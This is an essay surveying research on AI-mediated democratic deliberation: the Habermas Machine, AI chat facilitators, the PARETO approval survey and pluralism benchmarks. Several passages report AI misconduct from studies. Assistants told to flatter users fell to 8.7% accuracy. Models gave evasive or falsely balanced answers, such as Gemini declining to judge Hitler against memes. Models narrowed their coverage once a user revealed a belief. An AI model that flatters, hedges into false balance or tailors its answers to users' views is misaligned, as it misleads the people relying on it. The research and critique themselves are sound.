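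*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the revised statements as over-weighting the minority, which is true if each person should count equally. Under a rule that counts each side equally, such as maximum equal approval, the minority should have about half the influence, so 0.36 is too low.

The measure captures only roughly which way a statement leans, since an opinion's place on the line explained about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own position. It reveals little about whether the statement covers people's specific concerns. A statement could move towards the opponents of the Harbour Street closure by saying that "any closure should be cautious", without mentioning the hardware shop or Orchard Road. This may be why the measure looks reassuring even though outside raters saw no advantage in how the AI's first statements treated the minority.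 *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) also found some evidence that language models' summaries of larger groups represent people with minority opinions less well.

The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that objecting to a statement works. A mediator should respond to sincere objections, but this responsiveness would also reward strategic criticism. The participants in these experiments had little to gain from criticizing strategically.

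### A citizens' assembly and the case for open conflict

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK's population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited them. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group considered the same nine questions. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again.

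Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved the same way. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
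| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could have been due to chance.

A biased AI could produce shifts like these by nudging every group in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues found no reliable link between how far the statements leaned towards agreeing with a proposal and how many people came to agree with it, though their test could have missed a weak link. The shifts also don't follow one party's programme, since support rose both for easier asylum and for national pride. However, there was no assembly without the AI for comparison, and the sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a citizens' assembly normally includes. The Habermas Machine can't check facts, so if most of a group believes something false, its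 statement may well repeat the error.

Some political theorists would object even if every shift were sincere and well informed. Tessler and colleagues cite *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?*, a 1999 essay by Chantal Mouffe. She belongs to a school called agonism, which holds that some political conflicts should stay open. Agonists argue that every consensus leaves somebody out, and that presenting it as the common view makes the exclusion harder to see. They think people in a democracy need to treat their opponents as legitimate adversaries but can go on opposing them. If the council published a statement that "residents want a safer Harbour Street", the people of Orchard Road might find it harder to keep fighting.

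Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement as a record of "settled disagreement". This seems right in principle, but asking people whether they agree with a statement is a poor way to encourage such a record. An account of the dispute is a better answer to Mouffe, because both sides can accept it and continue to oppose each other. The answer is still incomplete, since whoever writes the account decides which conflict it describes.

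In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández similarly objects that participants in the experiments had no say in the questions and that the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This caution was reasonable with paid volunteers, but it may also have excluded the disputes that are hardest to mediate. A council could avoid part of this problem by letting residents propose the questions.

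### Agreement without conversation

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe disputes the system's appeal to Habermas, after whom it is named. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and doesn't say that deliberation should be organised to produce it. A machine that searches for the text people are most likely to endorse aims directly at consensus, and participants never have to justify themselves to one another.

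Palomo Hernández agrees that the design overvalues agreement and adds that it reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A supporter and an opponent of the Harbour Street closure could both endorse a statement without either answering the other's best argument.

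Privacy also prevents anyone from dominating a discussion by talking the most, and makes people less likely to hide an unpopular opinion. Tessler and colleagues concede that their participants missed out on body language and the chance to build relationships, and they recommend using the system as one part of a larger process. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue more generally, in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, that AI should help people reflect, understand each other and find where they agree, but should not reach conclusions for them. By that standard, the Habermas Machine is acceptable as a source of drafts for people to argue about, but it would be much harder to defend if a council treated the winning draft as the public's decision.

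The experiments can't show whether mediation works better than conversation, because the comparison groups only read and rated opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, had 1,173 Americans talk in 391 three-person text chats about facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid or federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

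During the discussion, the gap between the two members whose opinions were furthest apart shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale in groups that had only watched the video, by 0.45 in groups that had reflected in writing, and by 0.56 in groups that had used the chatbot. Ordinary conversation can therefore bring opinions together without any AI, whereas reading opinions did not do so in the Habermas Machine experiments. The chatbot seems to have affected when people changed their opinions more than how much. From start to finish, the average person moved 0.73 points with the chatbot and 0.79 with the video, but chatbot users made more of that change before they met the group.

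Li and colleagues also scored the quality of the discussions, giving credit for reasons, respect and attempts to find agreement. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the typical video group, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection without the chatbot did not detectably improve the discussions. The same AI model, Gemma 4 31B, served as both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have given higher scores to ways of arguing that it had encouraged. The researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and the scores agreed well.

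This design partly meets Volpe's objection, because people still have to answer each other. A council could use it before a meeting and have an AI draft the account of the dispute afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

Talking only to an AI appears to be a poor substitute for meeting opponents. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat one-to-one with leading AI models, most of them about policy proposals that earlier citizens' forums had considered. Average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the forums. But the forums had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. A mediator at least shows each participant the others' views, which these chatbots did not do.

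Having a human moderator may matter less than having other people to deliberate with. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a trial in Finland in which Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, meet by video with a moderator, or use an automated platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

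### AI facilitators in live discussions

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the Habermas Machine experiments. In the nearest controlled trials, an AI steers a live group chat instead of writing a statement for people to endorse. The results of these trials depend heavily on the task.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 groups of three on a hiring decision with one correct answer. Each member knew some facts about the candidates that the others did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early favourites. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate was 32.6% without the AI and 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group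 or privately to each member.

A dispute over values has no correct answer, so this success doesn't show that an AI can settle one. The finding about sharing information is still relevant to such disputes. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 without it. In the Harbour Street dispute, a facilitator like this might have prompted the woman whose brother uses the minibus to say so, and a summary can include her reason only if somebody has heard it.

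AI can also help people write their own messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) tested real-time writing suggestions on 711 people in 80 chat sessions, each with four three-minute rounds. According to the title, such help can make people less segregated by opinion. Less segregation could expose people to more disagreement, but the finding doesn't show that they would accept a shared text.

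### When something depends on the result

Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. That was easy in their experiments, where people were paid to discuss national questions and no decision depended on what they wrote. The people of Harbour Street would have much more at stake.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget among three charities. Their choices determined how the researchers split a real donation of $7,200. The two studies had 879 participants in total. In the larger one, 225 groups each tried two styles of AI facilitator and a discussion with no facilitator.

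The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. There may have been little room for improvement, because median agreement was already 91 out of 100 after the first round's discussion. Groups that agreed more also had more influence over the donations, which gave everyone a reason to compromise. In most political disputes, by contrast, a side often gains by refusing to compromise.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the chat records, however, participants did not share turns more evenly, and they sent slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Similarly, outside raters of the Habermas Machine favoured the AI's contribution without any measured gain in fairness.

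The facilitators also changed where the money went. One lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the other by 3.8. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI did this by repeating and formalising a participant's unusual proposals, which gave them more weight. They had not planned this analysis, so another experiment is needed to confirm the result. But it shows how a summary can favour one side without adding anything new, even when people are satisfied with the process.

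*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held separate AI-supported dialogues, then agreed on joint statements that they planned to publish. Many people had doubted that they would find meaningful common ground. However, each round had at most about 120 participants, all of whom already worked for peace, and there was no comparison group. The project shows that AI can help willing people write together during a war, but it provides little evidence about the many who would refuse to take part.

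People who lose a decision may accept it more readily if they understand the other side's reasons. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of an issue and displays these experiences next to the predicted support for a policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, every participant faced decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who explored the display thought the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other views better. This is a reason to prefer summaries that explain the dispute over ones that only state the consensus. The hardware shop owner would still disagree with a closure, but he might tolerate it more easily if he knew why parents wanted it.

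Organizers of real consultations also have to persuade people to take part. In a preregistered survey experiment with a representative sample in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI ran it (an "AI penalty"). The participants who liked Parisi and colleagues' facilitators had already agreed to join an online study. If residents who distrust AI stay away from a council's consultation, and most of them are on one side, everyone present could endorse a statement that much of that side would find unacceptable.

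## Surveys: people on each side rate AI answers

When people who distrust AI stay away from a consultation, the text it produces can please everyone present and still be unacceptable to a side that was absent. Survey researchers can choose whom to invite, so they can make sure both sides judge the same text. Stray and colleagues did this on a large scale and published the results as a dataset called PARETO. Participants read and rated short AI answers to political questions. Some answers argued for one side, while others presented both. The participants did not meet, and nothing depended on their ratings.

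### How the survey set the sides

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each, they looked for a "canonical question", a common polling question that captures the main disagreement. For gun control, they found three candidates in an archive of past polls and picked the one that had appeared in the most surveys, 39 between 1993 and 2024. They then reworded it to ask whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights".

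Participants answered the canonical question before they read anything about the issue, and their answer determined which side they were on. They had only two options, so a hunter who wanted both broad gun rights and stricter background checks still had to choose. In the results, "liberal" and "conservative" refer to these positions, not people's general politics, so a Democrat who supports the death penalty counts as a conservative on that issue.

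The researchers took the questions for the AI from Reddit, a discussion site, and edited them lightly. They wrote only one themselves, because they could not find a neutral post about school vouchers. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly loaded in either direction. For example, "Should Abortion be legal?" is neutral, while "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" leans against the policy.

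Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the ordinary replies of Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and one balanced answer. For the one-sided answers, it was told to state that side's arguments as facts, without disclaimers. For the balanced answer, it condensed both one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, then added a short opening and a closing paragraph about trade-offs. The supporters' paragraph came first for half of the questions.

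The 7,434 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with five statements about each answer and two about the AI behind it, which produced 208,152 ratings. Conservatives were harder to recruit, so the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. The sample was younger and more female than the country's population.

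### What both sides approved of

These are the average approval scores over all 20 issues. The last column counts the issues on which each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, ordinary reply | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
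| Llama, ordinary reply | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 with both sides, while abortion and healthcare were harder. Each issue's score averages the ratings of answers to all ten questions, so a good score can hide a few answers that one side disliked.

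Each type of answer had about 186 readings per issue, or 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average rating has a standard error of about 0.03. A new sample might produce a different winner on some issues, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead of twelve wins to three.

The clearest test of the balanced format compares GPT's balanced answers with its ordinary ones. The format raised conservative approval from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered liberal approval from 0.72 to 0.69. Compared with Claude's ordinary answers, the balanced answers scored 0.04 higher with conservatives and 0.01 lower with liberals. GPT-5.4 wrote every balanced answer, so the survey can't show how well another model would have done with the same instructions. A model might well score above 0.68 with better instructions, or with training towards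 equal approval, which nobody has tried yet.

Four of the five models gave ordinary replies that leaned liberal on average, and GPT's leaned furthest. The pattern varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most of the ordinary replies were more popular with the conservative side. Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores don't describe the systems people use now.

According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a later Washington Post test found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. But the Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, so the test probably overstates how one-sided the models are in normal use.

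Loaded questions lowered approval, particularly for the ordinary replies, possibly because a model either accepts or corrects the question's slant, and each choice annoys a different side. The raters were also judging replies to a stranger. A supporter of a higher minimum wage might dislike a patient answer to someone who asked how it could "benefit anyone", even if that answer might have satisfied the person who asked. This matters for public consultations, because residents' comments about a street closure will often be just as loaded.

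### What a score of 0.68 means

A score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved. It is an average rating, a little below "agree", which counts as 0.75. Very different sets of ratings can produce this average:

- If 36% of a side strongly agreed that they approved of the answer and everyone else was neutral, the average would be 0.68, with only 36% approving.
- If 91% agreed and 9% strongly disagreed, the average would also be 0.68.

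A council would treat a text that most people have no opinion about very differently from one that nearly everyone accepts but a small group hates.

Stray and colleagues counted an answer as liked if a reader's seven ratings of it averaged at least 0.75, and as disliked if they averaged 0.25 or less. Readers liked 42% of the balanced answers and disliked 4%. They liked 37% of the ordinary replies and disliked 7%, and they liked 34% of the one-sided answers and disliked 14%. More than half of the reactions to balanced answers were lukewarm, falling between the two cutoffs.

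Stray originally proposed measuring the percentage of people on each side who say that a text fairly includes their view, which would be easier to interpret than an average. The individual ratings are public, so anyone can calculate the share of each side that approved of a given type of answer.

### What balance costs

On average, people scored the balanced answer 0.06 lower than an answer that argued their own side, a drop of about 8%. The drop was much larger on some issues. Liberal approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services, and conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion.

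Stray and colleagues blame these drops on readers' dislike of seeing the other side included at all, but the format may also have contributed. Every balanced answer ended with a paragraph about trade-offs. A reader who believes that abortion kills a child may object to calling it a trade-off, even if she accepts that the answer should include the other side. Some participants complained that answers applied cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions, which they found dehumanising. Researchers could test whether the format contributed by removing the last paragraph.

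Stray and colleagues think balanced models could attract many partisan users because the average loss is small. Approval also correlated strongly with agreement that "I would use this AI to answer a question in the future." But nobody in the survey had to choose between a balanced AI and one that took their side. A small difference in ratings can lead to a large difference in choices, because if everybody slightly prefers one product, everybody will pick it.

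Other research looks at which AI systems people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on a study in which participants judged the output of four AI systems and then selected one, with an incentive to be accurate. Supporters of different parties chose different systems, even though the real differences between the systems were probably modest. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary evidence from X, where users can ask either of two chatbots to check a post. Republicans tended to choose Grok, which its developer set up to be "not woke", over the more neutral Perplexity.

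These choices suggest that political fit attracts people more than the PARETO ratings imply. But people may also choose a chatbot out of habit or because they know the brand, so the findings don't show that they would abandon a balanced one. A better test would give people a balanced assistant and a partisan one for several weeks and record which they kept using.

### Whether approval measures fairness

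Ratings on the five statements about each answer correlated so strongly that Stray and colleagues think all five reflect one underlying attitude. Earlier research on trust in newspapers found much the same for ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness.

The layout of the survey may have exaggerated the correlations. All the statements appeared on the same screen, so a participant who liked an answer could tick "agree" for every one. The statement that correlated least with the others was "This AI response is biased against my view", the only one for which agreement meant disapproval. Stray and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort that reversed statements require. Participants ticking the same box for every statement could also explain it, and if they did so, the true correlations are weaker than the measured ones.

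Strongly correlated ratings can still change by different amounts when the text changes. A balanced answer scored about 8% lower on approval than an answer that argued the reader's own side, but at most 2% lower on fairness. So the fairness statement measures something that the approval rating does not.

It still doesn't measure fairness very well. The one-sided answers were written to instructions to argue from one side's perspective, and they stated that side's arguments as facts. If people had judged the answers as a neutral outsider would, they should have rated the balanced ones much fairer. Instead they rated them slightly less fair, probably because their enjoyment of their own side's arguments offset their sense of fair play.

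Asking both sides corrects for much of this bias. Liberals may find a text that flatters them fair, but conservatives gave such texts an average approval of only 0.47. The two sides' combined ratings are therefore a better measure of fairness than either side's ratings alone, even if the statement mentions only approval.

None of the five statements quite matches Stray's original question, which was whether the response fairly represents the reader's view among others. A reader could agree with "This AI response includes my view" even if the response caricatured her position, and "This AI response is fair" doesn't mention her view. A future survey could use the original wording and show it alone on the screen, before any other statement.

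Participants also explained what they liked and disliked, and an AI model sorted their comments by theme. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised its balance, compared with 29% of those who liked an ordinary reply. About 40% of those who liked a balanced answer called it impartial even where it disagreed with them. People who liked balanced answers mentioned clarity and factual accuracy less often than people who liked ordinary replies.

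Of the few people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% complained that it was one-sided, although the two sides' paragraphs were the same length. The hostile media effect may explain some of these complaints. But equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, so some complaints may have been justified.

### Why an answer without slant can please nobody

In other surveys, people judge which way an answer leans. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes one by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of slant. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's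 models, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. These findings support the PARETO result that a simple instruction can make answers more acceptable.

An answer can be free of slant and still satisfy neither side, because slant is only about whether the answer favours one side over the other. If both sides rate an answer 0.30, there is no gap between their ratings, but neither side likes it. A refusal to answer is the simplest example. "Residents should make up their own minds about Harbour Street" favours nobody, but it leaves out both the hardware shop owner's arguments and the cyclists'.

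Grok's ordinary replies had a similar problem. Conservatives and liberals gave them almost the same average score, 0.60 and 0.61, but the replies were on the Pareto frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, another type of answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The averages also hid large differences between the two sides on individual issues. Liberals rated Grok's replies higher on abortion and a universal basic income, while conservatives rated them higher on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A model can look neutral on average while favoring one side or the other on most issues.

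The surveys of slant also divide people by party, whereas PARETO divides them by their position on each issue. A survey by party would mix the reactions of Republicans who oppose the death penalty with those of Republicans who support it.

The two approaches appear to give conflicting results about what people want. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the slant survey, covering models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without slant much higher in quality than answers that leaned towards either party. In PARETO, however, people gave their highest approval to answers that argued their own side.

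Part of the difference may come from the questions, since a reader can approve of a partisan answer without thinking it is better written. People may also be slower to notice slant in an answer they like. If so, the answers classed as unslanted would include many that pleased their readers, which would help explain their high quality ratings. PARETO avoids this problem because the researchers decided which side an answer would take before anyone read it. This makes it better evidence of how people react to one-sided answers, though only to ones that argue a side openly.

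### When one side is right about the facts

People can approve of a text that is wrong, or of false balance, which presents two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. This is the most serious objection to using approval as a target. PARETO can't settle it because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values. For example, they asked about a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

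Few people in the survey complained of false balance. Participants disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and the complaint appeared in 10% of the comments on those disliked answers, or roughly fifteen comments out of more than 3,700. The low number isn't very reassuring, because false balance does the most harm when readers fail to notice it. The study reports no check of the answers' accuracy, although many disputes about values also involve facts, such as how the minimum wage affects jobs.

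Stray and colleagues reply that people will disapprove of a text that makes a misleading argument for the opposing side, or a weak or incomplete case for their own. The text with the highest equal approval should then contain strong, honest arguments from both sides. They add that few real controversies are purely factual, since people also disagree about which sources and methods to trust. They leave testing the expected effect on accuracy to future work.

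A small example shows what policing would need to achieve. Suppose the council counts customers on Harbour Street and finds that 70% arrive on foot or by bicycle. One draft reports this, while a vaguer one says only that the sides disagree about how many customers drive. These are invented approval scores:

| Draft | Supporters of closure | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the count | 0.75 | 0.50 |
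| Leaves it out | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Maximum equal approval selects the vague draft, which omits the best evidence available. Supporters rated it lower because of the omission, at 0.66 instead of 0.75, but not low enough to change the result. Under maximin, the accurate draft, which includes the count, wins only if supporters rate the vague draft lower than opponents rate the accurate one, which here means below 0.50. This check on omissions therefore works only when the side that the facts favour objects strongly enough.

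Some evidence suggests that partisans can be good at catching false claims. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a 2025 study cited by Stray and colleagues, combined a survey with data from Community Notes. It found that people most often flagged false posts that went against their own politics. The more politically motivated users flagged more posts and were at least as good at telling true from false, though they were more biased. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people largely agreed with professional fact-checkers about the accuracy of news articles.

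Both studies looked at people trying to identify false or inaccurate content. A person rating her approval of a text has a different task, and she may never ask whether its claims are true. Surveys of AI answers could include a separate question about accuracy, and researchers could reject texts rated inaccurate before comparing approval scores.

Other recent evidence is less favourable to the policing argument. In two fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after consulting a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The chatbot's verdict changed their trust even when its politics differed from theirs. People accepted accurate corrections from the other side's bot, but wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed their trust. If readers often believe a mistaken claim from the other side's bot, they may also fail to object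 to one in a balanced answer. They might be more alert when both sides' claims appear together, which the experiments did not test.

Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that people can like a more accurate assistant less. They made several assistants from the same model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first assistant was correct 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the one told to flatter most 8.7%.

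About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of these assistants or used it to improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and they trusted it less than the one without special instructions.

These people were judging private conversations, where an assistant could flatter them without annoying the other side. When both sides rate the same text, flattering one will usually annoy the other, so equal approval offers some protection against flattery. It offers much less protection against vague wording that spares both sides an unwelcome fact. The study also measured accuracy on separate test questions, not on what the assistants told participants, so it can't show that people marked down particular true statements.

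*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three openly available models answered users who expressed doubts about the science of climate change, and then of vaccines and evolution. The models did not shift to presenting the scientific consensus and its rejection as equally credible. But nobody had trained them to win the doubters' approval. A developer who used equal approval as a reward would have to check that training did not make this kind of false balance more likely.

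Hall, who favours neutrality on questions of value, warns against applying it everywhere. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he gives the example of Gemini, which was asked in 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more and left it to each individual to decide. Hall thinks models should set out the main perspectives when evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is extremely difficult. He also told Harrison that people may see even a plain statement of facts as biased, a possibility he and his colleagues plan to test.

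Another objection is that repeating false or dangerous ideas helps spread them. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea has already spread if enough people believe it to cause a controversy, and that excluding its supporters may turn them against democracy. This is a good reason to report what people believe, but not to present those beliefs as well supported. An account of Harbour Street can report that opponents think most customers drive and, in the next sentence, that the council counted and found otherwise.

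Opponents might approve less of that account than of one that left out the count, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. Researchers could ask both sides to rate two versions of a balanced answer on a factual dispute, identical except that only one includes a well-established finding.

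## Text analysis: whether endorsed summaries say less

Every claim in a summary gives some reader a reason to reject the summary, so a system trained to win endorsement may learn to claim less. For illustration, suppose a reader endorses a text only if she accepts every claim in it, and she accepts each claim with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Then 90% of readers would endorse a text with one claim, but only 59% (0.9⁵) would endorse a text with five.

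Attributing claims makes readers much more likely to accept a text, because a reader can accept an accurate report of a claim she disputes. If readers accept each attributed claim with a probability of 0.98, about 90% of them will accept a text with five claims. An account of the dispute can attribute nearly everything in it, so it should be able to include more claims than a consensus statement can before readers start to reject it.

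The model overestimates how many endorsements a text loses by adding detail, because people's reactions to different claims are not independent. A resident who accepts one of the opponents' arguments will probably accept the next one too. In the extreme case, 90% of readers accept all five claims and 10% reject them all, so as many people endorse the longer text as the shorter one.

Readers also reject texts for what they omit. Suppose five reasons matter in the Harbour Street dispute, and each is the main reason for a fifth of readers. If a text omits a reader's main reason, she has a 50% chance of rejecting it for that alone. The table shows the share of readers who endorse a text, with and without this penalty.

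| Claims included | Plain claims | Attributed claims | Plain, with penalty | Attributed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 54% | 59% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 58% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 59% | 90% |

When readers mind omissions this much, leaving claims out no longer helps, and the fullest attributed text does far better than the shortest. Whether writing for endorsement makes summaries vaguer therefore depends on how much readers mind omissions compared with unwelcome claims.

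Readers notice when a text says little. In the comments that Stray and colleagues collected, people who disliked an answer complained of boilerplate talking points and oversimplification, among other faults, while people who liked one praised real-world examples and perspectives new to them. But all the answers were about 150 words long, so the comments can't show how approval changes as a text says more. Attribution also won't satisfy readers who object to seeing the other side at all.

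### Counting the views in an answer

Approval ratings don't show which views a text leaves out, so some researchers measure coverage directly. They often start from the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as reasonable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if its answer sets out that whole range. It also warns that a badly drawn window could lead to false balance.

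Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into the OvertonScore. They put 60 questions to 1,208 Americans, 15 on politics and 45 on personal values, such as whether soulmates are real. For each of three questions, each person wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight AI models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.

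An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give it an average rating of at least 4. For a single question,

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 out of a possible 1. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight answers represented it, the score would be only 0.69. When an AI judge stood in for the raters, three newer models, including GPT-5.1, did no better on the political questions than the best of the original eight.

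The score counts every viewpoint equally, however rare it is. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer scored 0.15 because it covered two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of respondents held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so the other 11 viewpoints had roughly one holder each. Tiny groups like these explain only part of the low scores. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of holders, and the models scored 0.43 to 0.53 on it. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher on that version than a hypothetical answer that represented just the largest group on every question.

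The pass mark, a rating of 4 out of 5, is also strict. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints. The pass mark is equivalent to 0.75 on the scale that Stray and colleagues used, and even their balanced answers averaged less than 0.70 with each side. Participants in the two studies answered different questions, but the comparison suggests that a text both sides find fairly acceptable could still count as covering neither side's views.

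By definition, adding a viewpoint to an answer can raise its coverage but never lower it. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one can lower approval, because one side may dislike seeing another's view and because longer answers are harder to read. Even measured coverage could fall, since a reader may feel less well represented when her view gets only one sentence out of nine. People rate only how well the answer represents their own view, so an answer could score a perfect 1 even if every group thought it was too favorable to all the others.

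Covering more views may conflict with looking neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage results on the political questions with the survey of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had the best coverage and was perceived as the second most slanted. The correlation was moderate (0.41) and based on only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance. A conflict is still plausible, because a generic answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views.

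Models also cover fewer of people's claims once the user has revealed a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) measured this by splitting people's written responses into single claims and checking how many of them an AI's answer included. Training on one side's approval would probably reward this loss of coverage, which is another reason to show both sides the same text.

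### Summaries of what each side argues

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, tested whether models can describe two sides from mixed commentary. They used 907 controversies from The Flip Side, a publication that prints opinion pieces from the American left and right with a one-sentence summary of each side. For each controversy, the models read about ten passages and had to write one sentence for the left and one for the right.

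Most of these sentences are attributed claims. In The Flip Side's own pair on the Hollywood strike, the left backs the strikers because it believes AI will soon threaten many workers, and the right blames Hollywood's troubles on its leftist politics. People on both sides could accept both sentences, but the sentences are about different things, so a reader would not learn from them what the sides disagree about.

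Six political science students judged how accurately a sample of summaries conveyed each side's stance, how strongly and how unanimously the side held it, and its reasons. GPT-4o's summaries scored higher than The Flip Side's on every measure, most clearly on reasons, where they averaged 2.9 against 1.8. They were also longer, at about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 20. In a text this short, one extra clause may be enough to explain why a side believes something.

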